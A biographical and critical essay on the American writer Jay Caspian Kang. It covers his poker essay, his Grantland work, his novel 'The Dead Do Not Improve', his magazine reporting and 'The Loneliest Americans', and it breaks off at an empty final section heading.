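# Jay Caspian Kang: his career as novelist, essayist and New Yorker staff writer

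## First essays, Grantland and "The Dead Do Not Improve", to 2014

Jay Caspian Kang (born in Seoul in 1979) is an American writer and a staff writer at The New Yorker. His work for the magazine made him a finalist for the 2024 Pulitzer Prize for commentary, according to his publisher, Penguin Random House. He has published a novel, *The Dead Do Not Improve* (2012), and a nonfiction book on Asian American identity, *The Loneliest Americans* (2021). He has also worked as a sports essayist, an editor, a television correspondent and a documentary director. Most of this work touches on race. He set out to be a novelist, but he was past thirty before anyone paid him much for writing.

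Kang grew up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Accounts of his undergraduate education differ. His publisher's 2012 biography said he had a bachelor's degree from Bowdoin College in Maine. *The angry, witty, adventurous life of Jay Caspian Kang* (2017), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), reports that he took a writing course at Bowdoin but graduated from City College in New York. *Jay Caspian Kang Explores Korean American Male Anger in New Novel* (2012), which Y. Peter Kang wrote for the magazine KoreAm after a four-hour interview, reports the same and notes that the publisher's biography omitted City College. Since the two profiles agree and were published five years apart, he very probably did graduate from City College. Kang received a master of fine arts (MFA) from Columbia University in 2005.

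Kang told CJR that at the time he "just wanted to make enough money to live and not have a job." For several years he taught world history and creative writing in California, surfed, played poker for more than 40 hours a week at the Commerce Casino near Los Angeles, and wrote two novels. The first took him five years and did not sell.

### Unpaid writing, 2010

While he waited for his agent to send out the second novel, Kang emailed sports blogs to ask if they needed a writer. FreeDarko, a literary basketball blog, took him on, unpaid, in January 2010. Its editor, Nathaniel Friedman, told CJR he didn't know why Kang wanted to write for it. Kang's first post, "The Lives of Others", paired Jeremy Lin, then playing basketball for Harvard, with the Chinese American rapper Jin, both of whom were competing in fields where most of the stars were Black. In the passage CJR quotes, Kang argues that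 Asian American men have spent their lives learning "to imagine White", and that Lin gave them a way to measure their own supposedly emasculated bodies against those of Black athletes. He wrote that this had nothing to do with basketball: "It's about our fucked up anthropology." The post relies on a "we" that Kang later came to doubt, and by 2017 he was calling the term Asian American "mostly meaningless".

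About eight months after that post, the blog The Awl ran Kang's *Who Is the Greatest Diva of the Last 25 Years?*, which is very different in tone. Kang scores singers on eleven weighted categories worth a total of 1,330 points. Pure voice and taking the listener on an emotional journey count for 300 points each, commercial success for 180, hand gestures for 80 and wearing insane hats (or aging into a drag queen) for 30. He includes Jordin Sparks as a control because she bores him. An imaginary "crack team" of statisticians outvotes him 13–1 on the weightings and tells him to grow up. Whitney Houston finishes just ahead of Aretha Franklin, mostly because of the national anthem she sang at the Super Bowl during the first Gulf War. Kang's serious complaint is that pop music has stopped producing singers who can make anybody cry, which he blames almost entirely on Beyoncé.

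A few weeks later, in October 2010, the online magazine The Morning News published *The High Is Always the Pain and the Pain Is Always the High*, an essay of about 5,000 words on Kang's years as a compulsive poker player. Kang told Nieman Storyboard, a website on narrative journalism, that he wrote it "a couple of years ago" and that it had been sitting on his hard drive. CJR says he wrote it five years before publication, but that can't be true of the published version, which describes losses in July 2006.

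The essay has seven numbered parts. The odd-numbered ones mostly tell the story, in card rooms in New York, Los Angeles and Las Vegas. The even-numbered ones are closer to criticism and cover, in order, the kinds of pain a poker player has to tolerate, the heroes film and television have made of professional gamblers, and addiction memoirs. Kang told Nieman Storyboard that he gave the famous players their own sections to show readers that they had the same problem as everyone else, at higher stakes.

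Its longest scene takes place at the Wynn casino in Las Vegas, where Kang has been winning since before dawn. He holds three tens against a stripper in heart-shaped sunglasses who has been betting wildly and taking everyone's money. He works out that only two hands could be ahead of his, rules both out from her betting, and decides she must be hoping for a flush. The next card is a king, which gives him a full house of three tens and two kings, and he bets all his chips. She turns over two kings and wins. He has lost $9,000. Then a $60 bet on a horse race, which he hardly remembers making, pays him $14,000.

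In the sixth part Kang attacks the kind of essay he is writing. He says the addiction memoirist asks the reader only to acknowledge suffering, not to recognize a mistake. He could, for example, report that he lost $18,000 in 36 hours, but he would be doing it to seem "more alive than you". He also complains that gamblers' stories always follow the massive loss with a massive rally, though he has just knowingly told one himself, writing "We all know the end to this story" as the horses come round.

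Taken alone, the Las Vegas scene is, I think, fairly criticized for letting Kang enjoy the glamorous win and disown it as well. The essay as a whole answers that criticism by showing that a gambler keeps playing because the game gives him a plot. Teaching history had no reversals of fortune to compare with a night at Commerce. "Only in losing could I find a story that made sense," Kang writes, and in the last paragraph he retells the hand and the horse race in two sentences and asks what other story he could possibly tell. Nieman Storyboard's *Losing in Vegas* makes much the same point, that Kang dissects his gambling life as a narrative while he is narrating it. The Morning News editor Rosecrans Baldwin cut some 1,800 words of literary history from an early draft, mostly on Dostoevsky's novel *The Gambler*, and Kang didn't miss them.

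The Morning News paid him $50, or a cent a word. In early 2011 The New York Times Magazine offered him $2 a word for a shorter piece, 3,500 words about poker, or $7,000 in total. On the same day Kang learned that his agent had sold the second novel. The Awl, citing a trade notice, reported that Crown had paid six figures for the North American rights. According to CJR, the magazine's offer, the book sale and a job offer from the sportswriter Bill Simmons all came within two weeks.

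Kang's breakthrough was less sudden than it looks. He told KoreAm that the gambling essay and another on the baseball player Ichiro Suzuki had sat unpublished for years because no one wanted them. Writing for little or no pay put his work where editors with budgets could find it.

### Grantland, 2011 to 2014

Simmons was then building Grantland, ESPN's website for sports and popular culture. He told CJR that he wanted people to write about pop culture the way they already wrote about sports: "more fun, more creative, more big picture, more argumentative, just different". He called the diva ranking the "quintessential example". He took Kang to lunch and offered him a position as a founding editor.

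The Los Angeles office had eight people. Kang's official job was editing, and Simmons remembered him as very good at spotting talent. Kang said he most enjoyed finding young writers and working out how to get each of them to "the best version of themselves". He also wrote long features, many about race, that mixed details from his own life with an argument about what an athlete meant to the public. The Ichiro essay finally appeared there in 2011. Grantland also ran a later top ten of the divas, which listed the scoring rules in use until that year and discussed whether "stank", one of the original categories, meant the growl in a singer's low notes or, as readers of The Awl had insisted, her whole vocal swagger.

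For *The End and Don King*, published by Grantland in April 2013, Kang followed the 81-year-old boxing promoter Don King for two weeks in Florida and New York. Tavoris Cloud, King's last fighter of any consequence, was about to meet the 48-year-old Bernard Hopkins in Brooklyn, and a defeat would leave King with very little to promote. The 2014 edition of *Best American Sports Writing* included the profile, and in 2017 Kang still counted it among the best things he had written.

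The profile is partly about decay, which Kang shows in frayed cuffs, mold in the carpets, and tourists who talk about King in the past tense while they wait to take a photo with him. It also argues about why the public sees him as a villain. King had run an illegal lottery in Cleveland and served four years in prison for manslaughter before he put together the Rumble in the Jungle, the 1974 fight between Muhammad Ali and George Foreman in Zaire. But Kang thinks the lasting damage to King's reputation came from taking money from his own fighters, who had grown up as poor as he had. In Kang's telling, after Ali lost to Larry Holmes in 1980, King paid him about $1.2 million less than his $8 million guarantee, then sent an associate with $50,000 and a release for Ali to sign.

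King saw himself as a man who had beaten racism and made young Black men rich. Kang calls this "undeniably true" and presents it alongside the theft. "There is no forgiveness for the hypocritical gangster," he writes. King was plainly neither all good nor all bad, and Kang told CJR that people who were one or the other were very hard to profile.

King also tried to enlist Kang. "You and I are colored people," he told him in his office, under a framed quotation from Theodore Roosevelt, and Kang shrugged and tried not to smile. Elsewhere Kang examines King's verbal blunders ("Beware the Ids of March"), which boxing writers had mocked for years. He found almost the same phrases in coverage going back two decades and decided that King made the mistakes on purpose, so that people would underestimate him and lose out in negotiations. That inference seems a bit quick to me, since a man can repeat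 an honest mistake for twenty years. King's memory is better evidence. He could recite lines from old contracts, and he quoted Kang's own questions back to him days later.

### *The Dead Do Not Improve*

Hogarth, a Random House imprint, published Kang's novel "The Dead Do Not Improve" in August 2012, while he was working at Grantland. The novel is both a detective story and a parody of one. Its title comes from a song by the band Silver Jews, as The A.V. Club's reviewer pointed out.

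Philip Kim, who narrates half of the novel, has an MFA and a job at a website that advises men whose girlfriends have just left them. After someone shoots his elderly neighbor, Dolores, Philip convinces himself that a Latino gang is killing gentrifiers in San Francisco's Mission District and that he is next. Masked men attack him, and he hides in a seedy motel, where another neighbor joins him, a woman he calls Performance Fleece after her jacket. The other half is in the third person and follows Sid Finch, a homicide detective who surfs between interviews. The two plots meet at Being Abundance, a group of vegan ex-hackers and activists with a restaurant and a grudge against the city's leading online pornographer. Dolores turns out to have been a famous porn actress.

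The novel satirizes nearly everyone in the city, including tech workers, surfers and students of creative writing. Much of the satire is about who notices whom. In a passage that Brian Hurley's review in Full Stop quotes at length, Philip watches a young couple from one of the new condos. The man constantly tries to chat with the block's Mexican residents, but in two years he and his girlfriend have never spoken to Philip, "because their safety was not compromised by my presence". Philip sees the couple's friendliness as a form of fear, and thinks they ignore him because an Asian neighbor does not frighten them enough.

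The comic novel draws on the Virginia Tech shooting of April 2007, in which Seung-Hui Cho, a Korean American student, killed 32 people. Kang told KoreAm that when news reports described the gunman as Asian, he knew at once that the gunman was Korean ("I would've bet all my money"), and that the book came out of that thought. He called the massacre one of the worst things in American history but said he could "almost relate" to Cho. He thought someone from the same immigrant group could recoil from the killer or identify with him, but could not look at the crime objectively.

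He meant the book to be about the anger of Korean American men. He had in mind men who grew up in violent households and whom other Americans saw as emasculated, a combination he thought produced a "weird violent mindset". He said the shooting had defined his generation of Korean Americans as the 1992 Los Angeles riots had defined the older one. He also thought the book had to be funny, or it would read as ranting.

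In the novel, Philip and a detective named Jim Kim have both had Kang's moment of recognition in front of the television. Jim suspects Philip of being a psychopath because he has found fake Wikipedia and Facebook pages in which Philip glorifies the massacre. Jim makes the book's best-known speech, about a "Korean crazy" that comes from centuries of living under other people's empires, until men "could walk around angry without recognizing anger as anger". CJR quotes the speech as if it were Kang's own explanation. Jenny Yap's review in Hyphen (2012), a magazine of Asian American culture, quotes more of it, including the part where Jim scolds younger men like Philip: "You grow up thinking you're white." This is a character's hostile theory, but it is close to what Kang was telling interviewers.

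It is a thin explanation of a mass murder because it generalizes from one killer to a whole people and rests on what Kang himself had seen and felt. Hurley makes the best case for the novel's approach. He argues that most Americans were satisfied with the explanation that Cho was a creepy Asian kid, whereas the novel's villains, who almost worship Cho, at least want to know what made him do it. Philip also has violent fantasies, about a man who has been slightly racist toward him. He says they sometimes convince him that he is sick, but "mostly it convinces me that I am a citizen".

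Readers wondered how much of Philip was based on Kang. "The backgrounds match up," Kang told KoreAm, but he called the narrator more earnest and hopeful than himself. In a piece for Gawker, he annotated a scene to show what had come from his life, hoping readers would find the details unimportant. He was also trying to avoid the role that the interviewer Colin Marshall (2012) summed up as "tribal writer", someone who explains his culture to outsiders. He told The Wall Street Journal that some readers expected an Asian American novel to include tiger moms, poverty or the aftermath of war, and that he hoped those readers would hate his.

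### Reviews of the novel

The reviews in Publishers Weekly and Kirkus Reviews were closer than CJR suggests when it says that the first "panned" the book and the second was more positive. The Publishers Weekly reviewer (2012) called Kang's voice "at once glib and vitriolic", found the attempts at feeling "shallow and contrived", and disliked the cliffhangers and the rushed ending, but counted the digressions on race and "Koreanness" among the book's "freshest and most absorbing" parts. The Kirkus critic also saw flaws, describing a structure "loose to the point of near-collapse" and held together by *Simpsons* references and easy digs at West Coast liberals, but decided that Kang "mostly earns the right to his metafictional games".

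The Los Angeles Times review is now most visible in the blurbs on Penguin Random House's page for the novel. Although publishers choose blurbs to sell books, the critic is quoted there as saying that the novel "uses (and sometimes abuses)" the conventions of its genre, before calling Kang "an author worth watching".

Hardly anyone defended the plot. Time Out's reviewer thought that only character and tone worked, but that they were almost enough. The A.V. Club's reviewer lost interest in the mystery around the middle and kept reading for the mood of the city. Yap wrote that the book "gets really good" when it reaches Virginia Tech, though she could have done without the slurs. Hurley, who admitted that he was writing his own San Francisco detective novel and was sick with envy, called it the best book he had read in years. They disagreed about how much it matters if the crime in a crime novel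 doesn't hold together. Readers who come to the book because they like Kang's essays will probably mind this less than those who want a murder mystery.

Kang has not published another novel. He told CJR in 2017 that he still sometimes thought of himself as a novelist, although he had not written any fiction since "The Dead Do Not Improve" came out. For a 2022 New Yorker column, he had the chatbot ChatGPT revise the novel. In April 2014 he left Grantland for New York, to edit Elements, The New Yorker's science and technology blog.

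## Magazine reporting and television, 2014 to 2019

Kang took the job at Elements because he thought it would get his "foot in the door" of writing for the magazine itself. He told CJR he soon found that almost everyone else at The New Yorker wanted to write for it too, "and those people are immensely talented". He also didn't like editing and thought he wasn't very good at it, at least at the pace he was working. He left in November 2014, after about six months.

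### White reporters and "Serial"

That same month The Awl ran *White Reporter Privilege*, Kang's critique of "Serial", a popular podcast in which the radio journalist Sarah Koenig reinvestigated a 1999 murder in Baltimore. The victim, Hae Min Lee, was the daughter of Korean immigrants. Her former boyfriend Adnan Syed, who was serving a life sentence for killing her, came from a Muslim family. Kang objected that Koenig, who is white, had made her own obsession with the case the real subject of the show, so listeners learned about two immigrant communities only through her. He said her being white was not a problem in itself.

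Much of Kang's critique concerns single words. In the second episode Koenig says that Syed and Lee both had immigrant parents and so understood the constraints, then plays a clip of Syed explaining that Lee "lived within the same parameters". Kang points out that Syed never says "immigrant". Koenig added that, and Lee's family had not appeared on the show to confirm or deny it. Kang also objects to her calling Lee's diary "such a teenage girl's diary", because it makes him wonder what else she had expected from a Korean girl.

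Many people read the essay, and some thought it unfair. According to ArtsJournal's *Why The Backlash Against "Serial" Is Plausible*, Conor Friedersdorf granted that reporters often make mistakes in unfamiliar communities but argued in detail that the objections to Koenig didn't hold up. The blog Electrostani accused Kang of "nitpicking". Kang's critics are partly right about the "parameters" clip. His main source was Rabia Chaudry, a civil rights attorney who grew up in the same circles as Syed and had brought the case to Koenig. She told Kang that dating in those circles was "such a difficult thing" and that people went to extremes to hide it. So Koenig was probably right about Syed's family, and the complaint holds only for Lee's.

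Chaudry also gave Kang a stronger argument, though he spends less time on it than on Koenig's manner. She believed that anti-Muslim feeling had shaped the prosecution's story of the motive, and that a mostly African American jury had seen Syed's supporters, in headscarves and beards, as strangers. If she was right, this bears on whether Syed got a fair trial, which much of the podcast was about.

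### Advertising and Black Lives Matter

By the time he left The New Yorker, Kang was burned out and unhappy with his pay, and he doubted that he could live on magazine work and books forever. He signed up as a freelance contributor to The New York Times Magazine and went to work for the advertising firm Wieden+Kennedy in Portland, Oregon. The firm wanted to make "branded content that didn't feel like branded content", he told CJR. He tried to persuade companies to sponsor publications with their own personality and readership, such as On She Goes, a travel site for women of color. The job paid much more than he had ever made in journalism, and he said he didn't feel compromised by doing both. But his home was in Brooklyn, and he gave up advertising after six months.

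For *Our Demand Is Simple: Stop Killing Us* (2015), a Times Magazine feature, Kang followed DeRay Mckesson and Johnetta Elzie from protest to protest for five months. Mckesson, who was 29 and had gone to Bowdoin, worked for the school system in Minneapolis. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, Mckesson noticed that the riots in news reports didn't match what people were posting on Twitter, so he went to Ferguson to see for himself. The police tear-gassed him at what he described as a peaceful protest. "Nothing I saw looked like America to me," he told Kang. He met Elzie at a training session on responding to tear gas, according to Fortune's *Johnetta Elzie and DeRay McKesson*, and the two began chronicling the protests on Twitter and in a newsletter that reached about 15,000 subscribers.

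Kang paid close attention to how Mckesson and Elzie worked. As Nonprofit Quarterly's *Will This Revolution Be Televised* (2015) recounts, Mckesson wrote a speech for the anniversary of Bloody Sunday, the 1965 police attack on civil rights marchers in Selma, Alabama, so that people could quote it on Twitter. Kang was with Mckesson and Elzie when they learned that Tony Robinson, an unarmed 19-year-old, had been shot dead in Madison, Wisconsin. They spent the evening piecing together who he was from a graduation photo and a few tweets. Around midnight, Mckesson showed Elzie the blood-streaked front steps of Robinson's home on his phone.

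The article's subtitle credited social media activists with building "the nation's first 21st-century civil rights movement". But Mckesson told Kang that he was mostly "preaching to the choir" on Twitter and that the heart of the movement was in shutting down streets and Walmarts.

Greg Howard of the Times Magazine told CJR that Kang had helped make Mckesson a national story and had played a small part in getting institutions like the Times to take young Black people seriously. Howard was praising his own magazine, and Mckesson and Elzie already had a large following, so it is hard to claim more than that Kang helped. David Remnick, the editor of The New Yorker, also singled out the feature. Kang had a lower opinion of his influence, saying, "I haven't had any scoops that changed policy."

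### The soccer article

"The Dark Side of American Soccer Culture", which the Times Magazine put online on July 12, 2016, made people much angrier. Kang had visited the Emerald City Supporters, the main fan group of the Seattle Sounders in Major League Soccer (MLS). He argued that such groups had taken their songs and marches from Europe, along with a "sense of denial" about the racism of some European fans. He thought American soccer had split into a white culture and a Latino one, which had held the sport back. As evidence from Seattle, he cited a chant about lining people up against a wall and shooting them, which he linked to English racists. He also cited stadium signs against racist speech, which he thought a progressive city shouldn't need.

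The league's commissioner, Don Garber, called the article "poorly reported, factually incorrect and irresponsible", according to Seattle Sounders' *MLS Commissioner Don Garber reacts to New York Times Magazine article* (2016). He complained that Kang had interviewed no players or officials and said that 30 percent of the league's fans were Hispanic. National Review went further and wrote, in a line that CJR quotes, that "the phenomena Kang is exposing simply doesn't exist."

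The Seattle Sounders report mentions what seems to be Kang's only surviving reply, a remark on Twitter that he had spoken with leaders of the fan group. The article neither quoted nor mentioned them. He may have said more, but by 2017 he was automatically deleting his tweets after a week or so.

Garber was defending his own league, and his figure proves little, because a league can have many Hispanic fans but few in the sections where people sing. Other critics had better objections. Paste's *A New York Times Trendpiece Takes A Shallow Dive Into American Soccer* pointed out that Kang quoted no interviews and relied on Bill Buford's *Among the Thugs*, a 1990 book about English hooligans written before money and reform transformed the English game. In Midfield Press' *The Other Dark Side of American Soccer Support* (2016), a Latino fan similarly complained that Kang had used the England of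 the 1990s to explain why Latinos were staying away from American stadiums. Midfield Press also noted that, apart from the lyrics of one song, Kang had seen no racism or violence in Seattle.

The most useful reply came from Karnik (2016), an immigrant who supported Minnesota United. In *Diversity in Our Stands Is About Outreach, Not Songs*, he called Kang's argument "complete and utter rubbish" but agreed that the crowds were too white. The signs Kang found suspicious had made Karnik feel safer. He blamed the lack of diversity on youth soccer, whose fees favor wealthy white families, and on clubs that made little effort to invite anyone else. He had bought a season ticket because the mostly white fans in the supporters' section thumped him on the back and shared their beer. That is one man's experience, but Kang's article included no Latino fan who said that English songs had kept him away.

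### Vice News Tonight

In mid-2016 Kang returned to full-time journalism as civil rights correspondent for Vice News Tonight, a news program on HBO. He had always loved documentaries and wanted to learn how to shoot, edit and record sound. He made several reports on the protests at Standing Rock, where the Standing Rock Sioux and their supporters were trying to stop an oil pipeline. Other reports covered the deportation of a Korean adoptee and the disputed theory that ancient marble statues were never meant to look white. He narrated the segments, did the interviews, and sometimes wrote a long article for the website.

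One segment, which earned an Emmy nomination, was an early report on high school students who had joined the national anthem protests against police brutality that NFL quarterback Colin Kaepernick had started that year. This was probably the film about Berkeley High School in California that Vice and HBO released on November 4, 2016, although the school newspaper's account does not name Kang. According to The Berkeley High Jacket's *BHS Football Anthem Protest Brought to the National Level by Vice* (2016), the film followed the football team as it planned to kneel together during the anthem and drew attention to segregation within the school.

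Kang found television harder than he had expected. After a year of it, he told CJR that a writer can "fake a lot and make one gesture seem like a lot", but a television reporter can't. His comment about writers also fairly describes what went wrong with the soccer article.

### Race, class and the staff job

A few weeks after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, Kang posted "An Open Letter to Fellow Minority Journalists", which the website Portside republished as "In Wake of Trump Victory". An editor at the Los Angeles Times had just told The Washington Post that his paper should look for writers sympathetic to Trump. Kang predicted that prestigious publications, which were short of money, would make room for such writers by getting rid of the minority journalists they had hired over the previous two years.

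Kang had seen that hiring begin at The New Yorker. About three years earlier, he wrote, all of the magazine's senior editors and all but one of their assistants were white. He and one of the few other minority employees on his floor used to schedule lunches to complain about it. After the Ferguson protests, the web team realized in meetings that it had no writer who could handle the subject, and the magazine went on to hire almost a dozen minority writers and editors.

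Kang doubted that the change would last, in part because so many of the industry's new jobs were bad. Publications had offered poorly paid fellowships and small web contracts, mostly for opinions on pop culture, and had seldom assigned the reporting that might teach a writer enough for a long career. He wanted minority journalists to "start building our own shit". He also said he had stopped using the phrase "people of color", which he had used freely in the "Serial" essay, because it now sounded too cheerful.

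The prediction is hard to check. CJR reported a year later that The New Yorker had given "a significant number" of minority journalists full-time positions since 2014, but that count presumably includes the people Kang already knew about. His complaint about the contracts is convincing whether or not the purge happened, because a writer who has only been paid for opinions about Beyoncé is in trouble when editors lose interest in her.

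Kang also writes bitterly in the letter that the real way into journalism is to be rich enough to take an unpaid internship or a $35,000 job as an assistant. The following summer, in July 2017, he told a panel at the Asian American Journalists Association's convention in Philadelphia that it was "a very, very bad time to write about race", according to Journal-isms' *4 Tackle Identity Question at Journalists Conference* (2017). He said everything had become standardized and too much of it was about representation in Hollywood. He had thought people would have stopped caring by then about who won Oscars. He also compared deportation stories, which he covered for Vice himself, to pornography, saying they were all the same.

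Kang then criticized his own motives. In remarks that CJR quotes, he said he was "still really pissed off" that Remnick had not made him a staff writer, and that he had come to think this was why he had "been so mad about media diversity". "That's fucked up," he added. "It's so privileged." He said he knew nobody in the media who didn't come from rich parents, and that writing about race had turned into "the racial anxieties of that class of people", which bored him.

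The confession doesn't discredit the open letter, because Kang's resentment doesn't affect whether The New Yorker's senior editors were all white. The confession does help explain why he had written so much about hiring at a handful of famous magazines, where few minority journalists of any class would ever work. His claim about rich parents is weaker evidence because it rests on the people he happened to know.

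Kang was clearer about the writing he disliked than about what should replace it, but that year he gave one example, "My Family's Slave", an essay in The Atlantic by the Filipino American journalist Alex Tizon about the unpaid servant his family had kept. Kang drew criticism for defending the decision to publish it. He called the essay "stunningly honest" about something the children of immigrants rarely discuss, "the old-world sins of their parents".

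### The death of Michael Deng

At the Philadelphia panel, Kang mentioned a forthcoming story, "Not Without My Brothers", which took him a year and a half to report and became a Times Magazine cover story in August 2017. It was about Michael Deng, a 19-year-old freshman at Baruch College in New York who died in December 2013, about two months after joining an Asian American fraternity, Pi Delta Psi.

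Deng died after a hazing ritual in Pennsylvania called the Glass Ceiling. According to Investigation Discovery's *Why Did They Do This To Him*, he wore a blindfold and a 30-pound backpack and walked along a line of fraternity brothers who tried to knock him down. He fell several times. Prosecutors accused the brothers of delaying before taking him to a hospital, where he died of a brain injury. *A Hazing Death at Baruch, 2 Years Later* (Gutish, 2015) reports that prosecutors charged 37 members of the fraternity in 2015, five of them with murder. Four men went to jail in January 2018, five months after Kang's article. Resonate's *Four Asian American frat boys jailed for killing college freshman Michael Chun Deng* (2018) reports that the court also banned the fraternity from Pennsylvania for ten years and fined it more than $110,000.

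Kang wanted to know what these young men had been looking for. The Awl's *The Loneliest Americans* quotes a passage in which he goes back to the first Asian American studies programs, which grew out of student radicalism in the late 1960s. Their founders built courses on personal stories of oppression and hoped that common hardships would produce solidarity. The ritual that killed Deng looks like a crude version of the same idea, in which the brothers created the hardship themselves.

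Kang wrote that "Asians are the loneliest Americans," a line that later gave his book its title. He was blunter on the Longform podcast that August, calling Asian American identity "basically just an academic idea". He said that a Korean child in America knows he belongs to a minority but feels no kinship with Indian children. He had written about a Korean family and a Muslim one as part of "our communities" in the "Serial" essay less than three years earlier.

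The journalist Nicholas Quah, an ethnically Chinese immigrant, wrote that he had not fully recognized a certain "emptiness" in himself until he read the article, and that he had never before identified with an American narrative. Mina Kimes, an ESPN reporter and a friend of Kang's, told CJR that whenever she tweeted his work on the subject, a hundred Asians replied immediately.

These reactions are awkward for Kang's argument. If people from different Asian backgrounds all recognize themselves in an article about having nothing in common, they share at least that feeling, though it may not be enough to make them a political group. Students who join an Asian American fraternity are also a risky basis for claims about other Asian Americans, because they are likely to feel the lack of an identity more than most.

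Kang told CJR in 2017 that he worried he might be running out of things to say about race. He had just sold a book on the topic. In August 2019, the Times Magazine published his long article on Asian Americans and affirmative action, a subject he later covered again at The New Yorker.

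## "The Loneliest Americans" and the Times newsletter, 2020 to 2022

In the late 2010s Kang grew tired of explaining how it felt to be Asian. Editors who didn't know him well kept asking for his views on matters like Scarlett Johansson taking an East Asian role, and his whole opinion was "Who cares?" In *The Unsure State of Asian America*, an interview with Rosemarie Ho for The Nation, he said he had spent the first half of his career writing a lot of pieces about his feelings and couldn't figure out how to get his politics into his work. A podcast, Time to Say Goodbye, was one of the ways he got past this problem.

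Kang started the podcast *Time to Say Goodbye* in April 2020 with E. Tammy Kim, a journalist and former lawyer who covered labor and immigration, and Andrew Liu, a historian of modern China. They named it after an Andrea Bocelli song that, by their account, first-generation Asian immigrants adore. In the notes to *EPISODE 1* (2020), the hosts wrote that they were sheltering in place and wanted an outlet for their thoughts on the coronavirus and Asia. By *EPISODE 4* they were asking how Asian American politics could get beyond professionals who wanted a "seat at the table".

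The protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd that May gave the show a new purpose, Kang told Lauren Ro in Vulture's *How Time to Say Goodbye Became the Only Asian American Podcast* (2021). He had come to left-wing politics mostly by covering protests, starting with Ferguson in 2014. He also said none of the hosts thought you could ask immigrants to forget everything else about themselves and "only think of yourself through economic terms". Kang wanted class at the center of Asian American politics but didn't expect it to replace ethnicity, which his critics sometimes overlook.

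Several episodes explored ideas that Kang later developed in his book. In *The Asian American vote, with Hua Hsu!* (October 2020), the hosts discussed how vague the Asian American label is, the rise of East Asian Republicans and political organizing on chat apps. All three subjects are central to the book's argument, which he published a year later.

### The argument of *The Loneliest Americans*

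Crown published the book on October 12, 2021. Its argument begins with the Hart-Celler Act of 1965. Congress had repealed the Chinese Exclusion Act in 1943 but left Asian countries with tiny immigration quotas. Hart-Celler ended the selection of immigrants by country of origin and gave preference to skilled workers and relatives of people already in the United States. Millions of Asians came over the next four decades, including Kang's parents, who arrived in 1979.

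Student radicals at San Francisco State and Berkeley coined the term "Asian American" in the late 1960s, hoping to unite people of Asian descent against empire and capitalism. Many of them came from families that had been in the country for decades and had lived through exclusion or the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. The newcomers, Kang writes in a passage quoted in Jewish Currents' *Bad Education*, "had never heard the term 'Asian American' before". Kang told Ho that if anyone had asked his parents about Asian America when he was growing up, they would have answered, "We're not Asian, we're Korean."

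Kang thinks the radicals' project failed because newcomers with no interest in joining it soon outnumbered them. His real subject, according to the New Yorker review excerpted in Bunk's *Searching for Coherence in Asian America*, is the newcomers' children, who grew up wanting a "hyphenated identity" that their parents never needed. They learned about exclusion and internment and claimed that history as their own, but Kang doubts that they can. He told Ho that Black Americans can trace their present situation directly to slavery, whereas most Asian families in America have "pretty shallow roots here".

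From this he concludes that "Asian American" describes a population rather than a political group. Even that population is uncertain, since its size can vary by billions depending on whether the speaker includes India and Pakistan. In practice, Kang says, most people mean East Asians.

Kang could check this conclusion against the response to attacks on Asian people during the pandemic. After two white autoworkers killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, near Detroit in 1982, Asians of different origins had organized together. Kang wondered whether they would do so again, especially after a gunman killed eight people, six of them Asian women, at spas in the Atlanta area in March 2021. In *Interpreting the Atlanta massacre*, the podcast's hosts asked whether this was a moment for solidarity or for splintering. By the time he spoke to Ho, Kang thought no movement had formed, though he said he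 might be wrong. He saw "a bunch of individual people being scared", and well-off Asians in the media who had gone back to discussing their Anglicized names.

The groups Kang found organizing effectively as Asians were mostly ones he opposed. Opponents of affirmative action were few, but they were vocal, used the Chinese messaging app WeChat well, and got money and lawyers from the American right, which is how they got a lawsuit on its way to the Supreme Court. Left-wing groups sought protections for laundry workers or the right of delivery workers to use a restaurant's bathroom. Kang considered that work very important, but it drew less attention than what he called the "big-ticket things" on the right. He also suspected that many liberal Asians quietly tolerated the conservative campaigns, and that more of them than would admit it had sympathized with Peter Liang, the New York police officer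 who shot and killed Akai Gurley, a Black man, in 2014.

The book's account of test preparation in New York is more sympathetic to people on the conservative side of these fights. Many working-class Asian parents pay private centers to prepare their children for the entrance exams of the city's elite public high schools. Less than 1 percent of the students at some of those schools are Black. Kang doesn't object to scrapping the exams, but he objects to calling the parents privileged, particularly when their critics can send their own children to private school.

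Kang proposes that upper-middle-class Asians "commit class treason against themselves" by using their access to the media, political power and money to make Asian American politics, "if it exists at all", about the Asian working poor. He thinks this would also help build alliances with other minorities. In his view, Asian progressives mostly want those minorities to see that they are struggling too, and a campaign for better film roles won't show that.

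### Noel Ignatiev and the use of memoir

The idea of treason comes from Noel Ignatiev, a communist who organized in factories and later taught Kang in college. Ignatiev's best-known book, *How the Irish Became White*, describes how oppressed Irish Catholic immigrants won acceptance as white partly by keeping Black workers out of jobs. He also helped found the journal Race Traitor, which called for "treason to whiteness". In part of the June 2020 podcast episode *Immigrant Race Traitors, the International Hotel, and Media Solidarity*, the hosts discussed how an Asian American might become a race traitor and considered the professional Asian class as an analogy.

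Kang told Ho that Ignatiev's thesis, that whiteness exists in relation to Blackness and that labor conflict shapes both, was "everywhere in this book". The thesis explains one of the book's starkest claims, quoted in The Millions' *Jay Caspian Kang Wants to Provoke You* (2021): "There are still only two races in America: Black and white." Everyone else, Kang continues, belongs to a demographic group heading toward one or the other. Upwardly mobile Asians, like Ignatiev's Irish, have to decide whether to finish becoming white.

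One of the reviews collected by Book Marks complains that Kang never explores the Irish and Jewish parallels very deeply. Kang also asks for a kind of treason that demands much less than Ignatiev's. Ignatiev worked in factories to learn how white and Black workers treated one another, which Kang still considers heroic. Kang saw his own job as persuading a broad audience that other politics were possible, although he jokes in the book that his readers are mainly "lawyers on planes, other journalists".

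Kang wanted *The Loneliest Americans* to be a polemic, and he thought the most effective kind would show a person working through the ideas, so he made his case partly through his own life. He told The Millions that he approached the book as a "novel" with himself as the central character. In an interview with Chenxing Han for the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, he said he wanted the honesty of James Baldwin's *Notes of a Native Son*, which had made him feel less isolated as a teenager even though Baldwin's life was foreign to him.

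The reporting was supposed to keep the memoir from being only about Kang. "I have a lot of thoughts," he said on Longform, and he talked to people to find out whether those thoughts were right. His interviewees for the book included men's rights activists who harass Asian women for marrying white men. Jewish Currents' reviewer considers the chapter on them his strongest. The men know a good deal of accurate history, including Chin's murder and the Exclusion Act. One of them describes looking around an expensive restaurant in Cincinnati and deciding that it all stood on the bones of people like him. That realization led him to the online forums where these men gather. The founders of Asian American studies had hoped that learning about oppression would produce solidarity, but it left these men with a grudge.

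### The missing workers

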